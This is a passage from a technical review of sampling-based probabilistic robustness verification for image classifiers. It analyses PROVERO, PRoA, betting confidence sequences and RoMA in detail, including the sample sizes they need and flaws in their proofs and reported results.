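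Moving to activations also introduces an error that Webb and colleagues did not have. They chose D, so they could sample from it exactly. Nobody knows the exact distribution of a language model's activations, so Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed approximation and sample from that. They traced their worst underestimates to the fit in the tails rather than to too few moves, so running the chains longer would not have corrected them.

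## PROVERO: a sequential test against a failure threshold

Splitting can reach very small values of p, but its guarantees depend on how well the chains of moves explore. PROVERO, a tool that Baluta and colleagues published in 2021, uses only independent draws, as plain sampling does, and gives up the ability to reach such small values. It returns Yes or No to the question of whether p is at most θ, rather than an estimate of p. The error probability δ and the margin η are fixed in advance, and the test is designed to stop early when p is far from θ. PROVERO needs only black-box access, so it also works on networks that add random noise to their own calculations.

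### The basic test

PROVERO works by repeatedly calling one routine, TESTER, which takes two values, θ₁ < θ₂. TESTER draws N perturbed copies of the image and compares the observed failure rate with a cut-off t between θ₁ and θ₂. It returns Yes if the rate is at most t and No otherwise. A No is wrong if the true failure probability p is at most θ₁, and a Yes is wrong if p is above θ₂. TESTER has no accuracy guarantee when p is between the two values.

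Two Chernoff bounds determine N. If p = θ₁, the observed rate overshoots t with probability at most exp(−N(t − θ₁)²/(3θ₁)). If p = θ₂, it falls to t or below with probability at most exp(−N(θ₂ − t)²/(2θ₂)). Moving t to the right makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so N is smallest where the two bounds are equal. Setting both to δ gives

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

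The number of draws is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between θ₁ and θ₂. It is also lower when both values are small, because rare failures have a small variance. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, direct estimation needs over 55 million draws because it does not use the threshold, while a single TESTER call with θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.101 needs about 4.6 million.

### Proving and refuting intervals

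If a classifier fails 30% of the time, a coarse test with far fewer than 4.6 million draws can show that its failure rate exceeds a threshold of 0.1. PROVERO therefore starts with wide intervals and narrows them only if necessary.

A proving interval has θ as its upper end. If TESTER returns Yes on it, p is very unlikely to be above θ, and PROVERO stops with Yes. A refuting interval has θ + η as its lower end. If TESTER returns No on it, p is very unlikely to be θ + η or less, and PROVERO stops with No. A No on a proving interval or a Yes on a refuting interval is inconclusive, so PROVERO continues.

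The first proving interval runs from 0 to θ, and the first refuting interval runs from θ + η to 1. PROVERO tests them in turn, with fresh draws each time, then halves both by moving the outer end of each towards the threshold. It skips any interval no wider than η. When no intervals are left to test on either side, it runs a final test with θ₁ = θ and θ₂ = θ + η and returns its answer.

A mistake in any of these tests can end the run with a wrong answer, so Baluta and colleagues divide δ among them. They bound the number of tests by

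n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η)

where a negative logarithm counts as zero, and run each test at δ/n. The division is cheap because N depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the example above n is 19.5, which raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 7.6 and each test's sample by 64%.

In the first proving test, θ₁ = 0 and the cut-off is also 0, so TESTER returns Yes only if none of the draws is a failure. This is the zero-failure rule, but TESTER takes about twice as many draws as the rule needs because it uses the simplified Chernoff bound.

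### A classifier with p = 0.3

For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the published formulas give these first six tests.

| Test | θ₁ and θ₂ | Draws | PROVERO stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving | 0 and 0.1 | 152 | no draw fails (Yes) |
| Refuting | 0.101 and 1 | 37 | 14 or more fail (No) |
| Proving | 0.05 and 0.1 | 2,110 | 154 or fewer fail (Yes) |
| Refuting | 0.101 and 0.5505 | 96 | 25 or more fail (No) |
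| Proving | 0.075 and 0.1 | 10,291 | 904 or fewer fail (Yes) |
| Refuting | 0.101 and 0.3258 | 277 | 54 or more fail (No) |

If p is 0.3, the first refuting test finds 11 failures on average. In about 19% of runs it finds at least 14, and the run ends after 189 draws. Another 67% of runs end at the second refuting test, after 2,395 draws, and nearly all the rest end at the third, after 12,963. The average is about 3,400 draws. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 for this example, which does not match any of these totals, but both 3,400 and 4,246 are less than one ten-thousandth of the 55 million draws.

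When p = 0.3, most of the draws go to the proving tests, which have no chance of success. In the most common case, the two refuting tests use 133 draws and the two proving tests use the other 2,262.

When p is close to the threshold, PROVERO has to run every test, which takes roughly 15 million draws here. That is well below 55 million, but more than three times what TESTER would need if it went straight to the last interval with the whole of δ. PROVERO also discards the draws from each test before starting the next, whereas Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test keeps them all and can stop after any draw.

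### The claim behind a Yes

A Yes is evidence only that p is at most θ + η, because the test may return either answer when p is inside the margin.

A Yes from a proving interval is stronger, because it supports p ≤ θ. But a proving interval wider than η can exist only if θ is larger than η, and θ never exceeds η in the settings that Baluta and colleagues used for their experiments. For most of the MNIST results they set θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. Every Yes at those settings comes from the last test and supports p ≤ 0.0011, eleven times the stated threshold. For ImageNet they set θ = η = 0.001, so a Yes supports p ≤ 0.002. An analyst who needs p ≤ 0.001 has to choose θ and η that sum to at most 0.001.

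### A gap in the proof

The guarantee for p > θ + η holds, but the guarantee for p ≤ θ fails at one of the settings used in the paper's experiments. The figures that follow were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

The proof uses the Chernoff bound exp(−Nη²/(3p)) on the probability that the observed failure rate exceeds p by at least η. The paper states the bound for every η between 0 and 1, but it is valid in general only when η is no larger than p. For example, if p = 0.001 and N = 1, the observed rate is 1 with probability 0.001, yet the bound with η = 0.5 puts the probability of a rate of 0.501 or more below 10⁻³⁶.

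This matters for the first refuting interval, which is as wide as possible and starts from a small value. Take θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. There is no proving interval wider than η, so the run opens with the refuting interval from 0.002 to 1. The bound on the number of tests is 12.96, so the logarithm is 7.167, and the sample size is

N = (√0.006 + √2)² / 0.998² × 7.167 ≈ 16.01

which rounds up to 17. The cut-off is 0.0538, about 27 times θ₁. One failure in 17 draws is a rate of 0.059, so PROVERO returns No on a single failure.

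Suppose that p is exactly 0.001. The correct answer is Yes, but at least one of the 17 draws fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁷, or 1.7%. This exceeds both the 0.08% error allowed for this test in the proof and the 1% allowed for the whole run. The later refuting tests raise the total rate of wrong refusals to about 2%.

A Yes answer is as reliable as the paper claims, because the faulty bound plays no part in limiting the chance of a wrong Yes. A wrong Yes can occur if a proving test returns Yes although p is above θ, or if the last test returns Yes although p is above θ + η. In both cases the observed rate is too far below p, and the Chernoff bound for undershooting is valid for every possible deviation.

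The error is also limited to certain settings and values of p. At θ = η = 0.001, wrong refusals exceed 1% only when p lies between roughly 0.0005 and 0.001. At θ = η = 0.01, the first refuting test draws 20 copies and needs four failures to refuse, which happens about four times in 100,000 when p = 0.01. At the main MNIST setting, the first two tests refuse on a single failure, but they draw only 49 copies in total, and the chance of a failure among these is 0.5% when p = 0.0001. The overall guarantee still holds there, although the individual tests exceed their shares of δ.

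An easy fix is to require two failures instead of one in the 17-draw test, which would lower the total rate of wrong refusals from 2% to about 0.4%. A more general fix is to compute the cut-offs directly from the binomial distribution. Neither the tool's project page, *Sampling-based Quantitative Verfication for DNNs*, nor the entry for Baluta and colleagues in an online publication list at the University of Toronto mentions an erratum.

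### How many draws the experiments took

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks. Thirty-three were MNIST classifiers with up to about 90,000 hidden units, taken from the benchmark of the ERAN verification toolkit, and five were standard ImageNet models with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They started with 100 images per network and kept those the network classified correctly. They tried 11 perturbation sizes on MNIST and 4 on ImageNet, for a total of 36,971 combinations of network, image and size. PROVERO finished within the time limits of 600 seconds per MNIST image and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

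Under 5% of those runs on MNIST and under 2% on ImageNet ended without a decision. As published, TESTER has only one cut-off and must return Yes or No, so the implementation probably differs from the published algorithm.

On MNIST, at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the average run took 80,424 draws, 687 times fewer than direct estimation. The median was 83,121, exactly the number a run takes if it completes every refuting test and the last test without stopping early, so early stopping did not shorten at least half of the runs. Nearly all of the reduction came from the sample-size formula, which takes account of the low threshold.

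For these runs, a fixed-size test would have needed fewer draws. One TESTER call on the last interval, with the whole of δ, needs 18,996 draws. An exact binomial test with the same θ, η and δ needs about 10,550 and returns Yes if at most four of them fail. Wald's test would return Yes after about 4,600 draws if none fails. PROVERO's design saves draws when p is far above the threshold, as in the example with p = 0.3, or far below a threshold much larger than η.

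For VGG16, VGG19 and Inception v3 on ImageNet, at θ = η = 0.001, the reported averages are between 644,737 and 664,397 draws, but a single run at that setting can take at most 177,452. Each average is probably the total for runs at all four perturbation sizes, which would make each run about 164,000 draws, again close to the maximum. At the reported 0.003 seconds per draw, one run would take about eight minutes, compared with an average of about 30 seconds per image on MNIST.

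The perturbations on ImageNet were also very mild, with a length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of at most 14/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the division by 255 suggests, a random perturbation of that length changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph by about 0.00014 on average, or about 1/28 of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Few classifiers would change their label under such noise, so a Yes at that size is a modest finding, though the experiment does show that the method runs on large networks.

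Baluta and colleagues also tested PROVERO on a network that uses randomness, a CIFAR-10 model trained with PixelDP. This defence adds noise inside the network and provides its own robustness certificates. On 25 images, with θ = η = 0.01, PROVERO returned Yes at the certified perturbation size and at five times that size. Each test again followed the full path of 20,753 draws, and took about 1,500 seconds because the network averages 25 noisy passes for every input. They describe the result as a failure rate below 0.01, but it supports only a bound of 0.02.

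### Comparison with ERAN

Baluta and colleagues considered ERAN the most scalable deterministic verifier of its time. It could not read the ImageNet models until its developers added support for the file formats, and it then ran out of time on all five. On MNIST, Baluta and colleagues used DeepZono, the less precise of ERAN's two fast analyses, because the other, DeepPoly, ran out of memory on their machine. For pixel changes above 0.05, DeepZono was inconclusive on more than half of the inputs. PROVERO returned Yes or No in over 95% of the inconclusive cases.

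PROVERO gives an answer more often than ERAN largely because it checks a weaker property. ERAN tries to prove that no adversarial example exists. Some of the inputs on which it was inconclusive must have had one, and no sound verifier could have certified those. PROVERO still returns Yes for such an input if failures are rare enough.

Baluta and colleagues also report, as a sanity check, that PROVERO returned Yes whenever ERAN certified an input. A certified input has no failures to sample, so a No would have revealed a bug in one of the tools. The agreement does not show how PROVERO behaves when p is close to the threshold.

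The comparison also reflects ERAN as it was around 2020. Newer deterministic verifiers, several of them cited in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), compute bounds for many subproblems in parallel and add cutting planes, which are constraints that tighten the over-approximation without excluding any output the network can produce. ERAN's failure rate on the MNIST networks therefore does not indicate what current tools can prove.

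Sampling still has one advantage over the newer tools. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that all the leading verifiers they know of can fail to guarantee the behaviour of a deployed network. Those verifiers bound the output that exact arithmetic would give, while the deployed network rounds its numbers and may add them in a varying order. PROVERO runs the network itself, so if it tests the deployed version on the deployed hardware, its count includes any label changes caused by rounding.

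Exact counting is an alternative to sampling when the set of possible inputs is small. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count the misclassified inputs of networks that store numbers at low precision. In one example, they vary two of the 22 voice measurements that a network uses to detect Parkinson's disease. Each can take 33 values, which gives 1,089 inputs. One network misclassifies 12 of them and another misclassifies 273, though running the networks on every input would also give these exact counts. They also reimplemented PROVERO's algorithm for low-precision networks and report that their own method performed better. Counting is harder for images, which have far too many possible inputs to list.

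### Adversarial hardness

PROVERO tests one perturbation size at a time. Baluta and colleagues repeat the test at different sizes to find the largest size at which it still returns Yes, which they call the adversarial hardness of the image. They use θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. With these settings, high adversarial hardness means that random noise must be strong to change the label in more than about one or two draws in a thousand.

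They compared hardness with the results of two attacks that use the network's gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed box. They ran PGD at 30 box sizes and recorded the smallest at which it succeeded. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the change with the smallest total length that alters the label. For each network, they calculated Pearson's correlation between hardness and the size that each attack needed, using 25 images. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line.

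The average correlation over the 38 networks was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, although the paper's individual C&W figures average 0.835. The correlations vary a good deal between networks.

| Networks | Average with PGD | Average with C&W |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Five ImageNet models | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Lowest single network | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 images. Baluta and colleagues state that every correlation is significant at the 0.01 level, but a correlation of 0.39 on 25 images has a p-value of about 0.06. They leave out the cases where an attack failed, and those may well be the most robust images.

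Still, within one network, images that resist random noise also tend to resist attack, probably because both kinds of resistance grow with distance from the decision boundary. This link could help an analyst with only black-box access find the weakest images in a test set.

A correlation does not show that the two sizes are close. For example, a linear classifier might give all 784 pixels of an MNIST image weights of equal magnitude. An attacker moves every pixel in the harmful direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. Ignoring the limits on brightness, the random changes have to be about 16 times as large as the attacker's before one draw in a thousand fails. This ratio is the same for every image, so hardness and attack size have a correlation of 1, even though hardness is about 16 times the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

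The correlations also do not show that hardness ranks networks correctly, which is the use Baluta and colleagues propose. They calculated each correlation across the images of a single network, and the ratio between the two sizes can differ from one network to the next. If a classifier looks at only one pixel, random changes cannot cancel out, so the ratio is close to 1. Suppose an attacker needs to change each pixel by 0.01 to defeat the earlier classifier and by 0.1 to defeat the one-pixel classifier. Their hardness values are about 0.16 and 0.1, so the earlier classifier ranks as more robust even though it is ten times easier to attack.

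## PRoA: adaptive Hoeffding bounds for rotation, blur and colour change

PROVERO discards its draws after each test and divides δ among the tests. *PRoA*, which Tianle Zhang, Wenjie Ruan and Jonathan Fieldsend published in 2022, keeps every draw in one running count and checks the count after each batch. Its bound stays valid however often the analyst checks. PRoA also rotates, shifts, rescales, recolours or blurs the whole image by a random amount, instead of adding noise to each pixel.

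### Perturbations with a few random parameters

A functional perturbation is a function that takes an image and a short list of parameters and returns an altered image. Rotation has one parameter, the angle. A shift has two, one for each direction, and so does a joint change of brightness and contrast. Gaussian blur has one, which sets how far each pixel's brightness spreads to its neighbours. PRoA draws these parameters at random, so the perturbation distribution D is over parameter values such as angles or blur widths, and p is the probability that the classifier fails under a perturbation drawn from D.

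Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend give the example of a self-driving car whose camera vibrates on a bumpy road and takes tilted or blurred photographs. A person still recognises everything in them, but their pixel values are far from those of the originals. If a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, the pixels along it change by the full brightness range. The shifted image therefore lies outside the ±0.1 box of the MNIST example, and a box wide enough to include it would include every possible image.

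The choice of D matters here as it did for pixel noise. The PRoA paper gives a range for each parameter but does not specify the distribution over it, though uniform is the natural reading. Suppose the range is ±30 degrees and a classifier keeps its label only up to a tilt of 28 degrees. With uniform angles, p is 6.7%. With angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, truncated at ±30, p is about 0.24%. The classifier would therefore pass a 5% threshold only in the second case. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the perturbation distribution is unknown.

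When only rotation varies, testing 601 angles spaced 0.1 degrees apart would cover the whole range and usually give a good estimate of p without random sampling. But this grid would miss any label change confined to the gap between two neighbouring angles, and the number of grid points multiplies with each extra parameter. Random draws can land in those gaps, and the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of parameters.

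### Stopping when the bound looks good

An analyst rarely knows in advance how many samples it will take to decide whether p is below θ. If the analyst recomputes an ordinary upper bound on p after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below θ, the stated confidence no longer holds.

With θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the exact binomial bound falls to 0.001 after 4,603 draws with no failures, 6,636 with one, or 8,403 with two. An analyst who fixes one of these sample sizes in advance wrongly certifies a classifier with p just above 0.001 in at most 1% of runs. Checking at all three points and stopping as soon as the bound allows certification raises this to about 2%, and every further check adds to the risk.

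If the number of draws is unlimited, an error is certain eventually. The sample can grow a hundredfold any number of times, and each time the earlier draws make up only 1% of the new sample, so the next check is an almost independent chance of error.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, tested this on Hoeffding's bound. They simulated 1,000 unbiased random walks and used the bound to draw a line that a walk has at most a 5% chance of being beyond at any one time. About 25% of the walks crossed the line at some point in the first 100,000 steps. They also proved that a bound is safe for every stopping rule if and only if the walk is unlikely ever to cross it, because one possible rule is to stop at the first crossing.

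### The adaptive Hoeffding inequality

The inequality that Zhao and colleagues derived, and that PRoA uses, widens Hoeffding's margin just enough to meet this condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate stays within ε(n) of the true rate at every sample size n, where

ε(n) = √( [0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n )

None of their 1,000 simulated walks crossed the corresponding line.

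We can recover the constants by dividing the sampling into stretches, with n growing by a factor c = 1.1 in each. One version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a running sum crosses a given level at any point within a fixed number of draws, not only at the end. For the k-th stretch and the boundary √(n(a·ln k + b)), it gives a crossing probability of at most k^(−2a/c)·exp(−2b/c). With a = 0.6, the exponent 2a/c is 1.09, just above 1, so the sum of k^(−1.09) over all k is finite. The sum is about 11.6, which Zhao and colleagues round up to 12, and allowing for errors in both directions doubles it to 24. The double logarithm appears because the boundary depends on ln k, and k grows with the logarithm of n.

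At n = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the two terms in the bracket are 2.99 and 4.32, and the half-width ε is 0.0027. If the analyst fixes the sample size in advance, Hoeffding's two-sided bound gives a half-width of 0.0016. The adaptive bound needs about 2.8 million draws to match that.

A simpler repair is to set a maximum of T draws and give each possible stopping point an error probability of δ/T, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) does in a lemma. For T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, the two-sided half-width at the last draw is 0.0031, slightly worse than with the adaptive bound. For very small δ, the simpler repair can be better. One PRoA experiment uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a maximum of 10,000 draws, which gives a half-width at the last draw of 0.0406 with the simpler repair and 0.0416 with the adaptive bound. Hoeffding's margin for a fixed sample size is the square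 root of a quantity divided by n. In this experiment, dividing δ by T adds 4.6 to that quantity, and the adaptive inequality adds 5.4. The 5.4 comes from the adaptive inequality's double logarithm, its constant of 24, and its factor of 1/1.8 on ln(1/δ), where Hoeffding's has 1/2. Only the part due to that factor grows as δ shrinks.

PRoA's stopping rule compares the observed failure rate r with the threshold after each batch:

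- If r + ε(n) ≤ θ, PRoA certifies the image.
- If r − ε(n) > θ, PRoA refuses to certify it.
- Otherwise PRoA draws another batch, or ends without a verdict once it reaches the maximum.

With the last option, PRoA does not need the margin η, because it never has to decide a case too close to the threshold. At θ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, PRoA issues a certificate after 6,913 draws if none of them fail. If half of all draws fail, it refuses one after about 84 draws.

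*ProTIP* (2024) applies adaptive inequalities to text-to-image models. In one of its examples, Hoeffding's inequality with 50 samples leads to the wrong conclusion, while the adaptive procedure uses 78 samples and reaches the right one.

PRoA's definition of robustness is less clear than its stopping rule. Under this definition, a network is robust at an image if p is below the threshold "with probability at least 1 − δ". Since p is a constant, δ can only refer to the randomness of the sampling, as it does in the inequality. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise nested definitions of this kind because they are hard to interpret and each layer adds a parameter to justify.

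### The score-gap condition

PRoA measures changes in class scores instead of counting label changes directly. It computes d = (s₁ − s₂)/2, half the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image, s₁ and s₂. A perturbed copy counts as stable if every class score differs from its original value by less than d. The leading class then stays above s₁ − d, and every other class stays below s₂ + d. Both limits equal the midpoint of s₁ and s₂, so the label cannot change.

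The label can stay the same even when this condition fails. Suppose three classes have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so d is 0.15, and a perturbation changes the scores to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The classifier gives the same label with more confidence, but PRoA counts a failure because two scores have moved by 0.2. The effect is strongest for images whose top two scores are close. If they are 0.42 and 0.40, PRoA counts any perturbation that moves a score by more than 0.01 as a failure.

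PRoA therefore estimates a rate that is at least as high as the probability p of a label change. If that rate is below θ, so is p, and the certificate is valid. But if PRoA refuses to certify, that does not show that p is above θ.

This caution has no benefit in PRoA, because the algorithm reduces each draw to a 1 or a 0 before it applies the inequality, and the inequality works equally well if the 1 means that the label did not change. Counting unchanged labels on the same draws would certify every image that PRoA certifies, and possibly more, without using the scores. PRoA takes the condition from CC-Cert, where it is more useful because CC-Cert works with the size of the movement instead of a count.

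### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend set θ to 5% in all their experiments. On CIFAR-10, they tested three versions of ResNet18 with 1,000 images each: one trained normally, one trained on adversarial examples from a PGD attack, and one trained against a perceptual attack, which uses a distance measure that roughly matches human vision. They also ran a grid search on each image for any parameter value that made the classifier fail. The table gives results for the first two networks at δ = 10⁻⁴.

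| Perturbation and range | Ordinary: survived grid | Ordinary: certified | Adversarial: survived grid | Adversarial: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±35° | 26.9% | 32.0% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Shift, ±30% of width | 62.8% | 79.4% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Scaling, 0.7 to 1.3 | 45.4% | 67.1% | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| Hue, ±90° | 76.9% | 79.6% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Saturation, ±30% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 74.5% | 80.3% |
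| Brightness and contrast, ±30% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 31.5% | 35.7% |
| Blur, variance 0 to 9 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 18.8% |

The ranges for hue and saturation are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives ±60° and ±50% instead.

The certified share should normally be higher than the share that survives the grid search, since certification allows failures on 5% of draws and the grid search allows none. But for the adversarially trained network, the certified share is lower under rotation and hue. The pattern is stronger for the network trained against the perceptual attack, where 16.7% of images survive the grid of rotations and 12.9% are certified. An image that survives the whole grid probably has a p close to zero, so a test that counted labels would almost always certify it. The score-gap condition is the likely cause. Adversarial training tends to make a network less confident, which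 narrows the gap between its top two scores and makes the condition harder to meet.

Both kinds of robust training lowered the certified share for every perturbation except blur. Some of this drop may also come from the score-gap condition, and some from the robust networks' lower accuracy (82.4% and 83.9%).

The baseline was SRC, a sampling method that Huang and colleagues published in 2021 and that Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend extended to functional perturbations. PRoA certified more images in almost every comparison. For scaling on the ordinary network, PRoA certified 67.1% of images and SRC certified 49.7%. PRoA's shares changed little when δ fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³⁰, for example from 32.0% to 30.3% for rotation on the same network. But small differences between the reported shares mean little. In seven of the 21 combinations of network and perturbation, PRoA certified fewer images at δ =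 10⁻⁴ than at 10⁻¹⁵, by up to 2.4 percentage points, although a looser δ should make certification easier.

In a separate run on 500 images, with changes of brightness and contrast, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a maximum of 10,000 draws, PRoA certified 434 images, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided. At 10,000 draws, PRoA cannot decide when the observed rate lies between about 0.8% and 9.2%, but few images fell into this wide band. PRoA decided all but two of the 82 images on which SRC could not reach a result. It rejected 32 images that SRC certified, as expected if their labels stayed the same but their scores changed too much.

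### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used four pretrained networks with 4 to 87 million parameters and 500 test images. Rotations ranged up to 30 degrees in either direction. The table gives the shares of images that PRoA certified at θ = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Perturbation | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNetV2-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 43% | 49% | 54% | 41% |
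| Shift | 47% | 57% | 57% | 49% |
| Scaling | 44% | 51% | 54% | 43% |
| Hue | 48% | 57% | 63% | 54% |
| Saturation | 72% | 81% | 86% | 73% |
| Brightness and contrast | 62% | 65% | 40% | 34% |
| Blur | 8% | 17% | 17% | 30% |

No network was the most robust to every perturbation. The Vision Transformer, the most accurate of the four, had the lowest share for rotation, scaling, and brightness and contrast, but the highest for blur.

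These shares measure stability and do not require a correct label. ResNetV2-50 reached 86% for saturation, above its listed accuracy of 80.1%. PRoA's definition of robustness requires the true class, and its algorithm records whether the original prediction was correct, but the test never uses that record.

The average time per image ranged from 3.9 to 70.7 seconds on one desktop graphics card. Where the paper reports the number of draws, the average was between 2,420 and 9,950. Blur needed the fewest draws on every network because it quickly produced errors on most images, and PRoA needs far fewer draws to reject such an image than to certify a stable one.

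PRoA had the highest certified share, or tied for it, in 25 of the 28 comparisons with SRC and the Agresti-Coull interval, which approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve. It was also slower in most of them. On MobileNetV2 under rotation, it took 8.4 seconds, compared with 5.1 for each baseline. PRoA's higher shares than Agresti-Coull most likely come from drawing more copies rather than from its inequality, because the Agresti-Coull interval is much narrower at an equal number of draws near the 5% threshold. However, the Agresti-Coull interval, like the Wald interval, does not guarantee its stated confidence.

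At δ = 10⁻⁴, the certified share for ResNetV2-50 under rotation was 57.8%. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend describe this as 99.99% confidence that 57.8% of images have a more than 5% chance of failure. They must mean less than 5%. The 99.99% figure is also too high for a claim about all 500 images at once, which holds with at least 95% probability.

### Betting against a candidate failure rate

The adaptive inequality remains valid under repeated checking, but like Hoeffding's inequality, it gives a wide margin when failures are rare. Its margin produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each draw, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true value. Later work uses confidence sequences that become narrower when p is close to zero. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs them from an imaginary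 betting game. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each draw is a failure.

For a candidate failure probability, say 0.05, a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if that value were correct. A bet on failure pays 1/0.05, or 20, times the stake, and a bet on survival pays 1/0.95 times the stake. A gambler starts with one unit and divides all the money between the two outcomes before every draw. After H failures in t draws, the gambler places a share of (H + ½)/(t + 1) on failure, which is a slightly smoothed version of the observed failure rate.

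If 0.05 is the true value, no strategy makes money on average. Then, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So if it reaches 1/δ, the analyst can rule out 0.05. Because the gambler's stakes do not depend on the candidate, the same test applies to every candidate at once, and the values that remain form an interval. The analyst can check the results after every draw and stop at any time.

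If no draw fails, the gambler soon bets nearly everything on survival, and each draw then multiplies the money by almost 1/0.95. The money reaches 10¹⁰ after 522 draws. The next table compares the number of draws needed to certify p ≤ 0.05 in this case.

| δ | PRoA | Betting | Zero-failure rule, N fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3,827 | 245 | 180 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6,913 | 522 | 449 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 17,170 | 1,429 | 1,347 |

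The difference grows as the threshold falls. To certify at θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PRoA's inequality needs about 7.4 million draws without a failure, betting needs about 9,770 and the zero-failure rule needs 4,603. Betting also allows more failures. After 10,000 draws at θ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it can certify with about 345 failures, while PRoA's bound allows at most 83.

Voráček tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers that label an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it. The task was to decide whether the winning label had enough of the vote to certify robustness to attacks of a given size. For the smallest of three attack sizes, the betting sequence needed 531 draws on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method that tests at a few preset sample sizes. For the largest attack size, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

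He also built a sequence from ordinary binomial intervals, updating it only when the number of draws reaches a power of two and setting aside a share of δ for each update. In theory, its width shrinks slightly faster than that of the betting sequence as draws accumulate, but in the experiment it needed 635 draws, compared with 531 for the betting sequence. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to the same kind of voting classifier, using scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes.

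*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent application closer to PRoA's original question, studies compilers that rewrite a network to make it run faster. This can change how numbers round, and occasionally the label. The method makes randomly perturbed copies of an image, runs the original and compiled networks on each copy, and counts the copies on which the two labels differ. A sequential test, based on either a confidence sequence or binomial intervals corrected for repeated checks, accepts when the upper bound is at most θ and rejects when the lower bound exceeds θ + η. If it reaches its maximum number of draws first, it returns no verdict.

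At θ = 0.001 the test accepted 817 of 840 combinations of image and compiler, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. Li and colleagues also compared it with a family of interval tests like PROVERO's, this time testing how often noise changes a single network's label. The interval tests needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws, even though they may give either answer when p lies inside the margin. For the new test, either answer there counts as an error.

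## RoMA and CC-Cert: using confidence scores instead of counted failures

PRoA computes class scores for every perturbed copy of an image, then reduces them to a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the label changed. RoMA and CC-Cert, both from 2021, retain the scores. If none of 1,000 copies changes label, the failure count is zero whether the wrong labels reached 5% confidence or 49%, although the second case looks much closer to failure. RoMA and CC-Cert use the spread of the scores to estimate how often the label would change, even when such failures are too rare to appear in the sample. They extrapolate from ordinary random samples, whereas multilevel splitting uses scores to steer further sampling towards actual failures.

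Extrapolating from the scores to a lower p than the zero-failure rule allows requires an assumption about scores outside the sample. Suppose that N draws produce only low scores for the wrong labels. A second classifier could behave identically on all but a fraction q of the perturbations, and give a wrong label with full confidence on that fraction. With probability (1 − q)^N, all N draws miss that fraction and the two classifiers produce exactly the same scores. A method that is valid for every classifier therefore cannot claim a p below the zero-failure bound, which is 0.0046 for 1,000 draws at δ = 0.01.

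### Distinctly adversarial inputs

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, count a perturbed image as a failure only if the classifier gives it a wrong label with confidence at or above a cut-off c. They call such an image distinctly adversarial. They reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low, so a wrong label at 20% confidence matters less than one at 80%. They consider random faults, such as scratches on a camera lens, and not malicious attackers.

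For each draw, RoMA records h, the highest confidence the network gives to any label other than the original one. If the cut-off c is above 0.5, a draw is distinctly adversarial exactly when h reaches c, because two labels cannot both have more than half of the total confidence. Levy and Katz state this equivalence for every cut-off, but it fails below 0.5, where a wrong label can reach the cut-off while the original label still has higher confidence.

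The algorithm then checks whether the recorded values follow a normal distribution. It uses the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the sample with a fitted normal curve and gives extra weight to the tails. The sample passes if truly normal data would show at least as large a mismatch more than 15% of the time. If it doesn't pass, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation to every value:

B(h) = (h^λ − 1)/λ, or ln h when λ = 0

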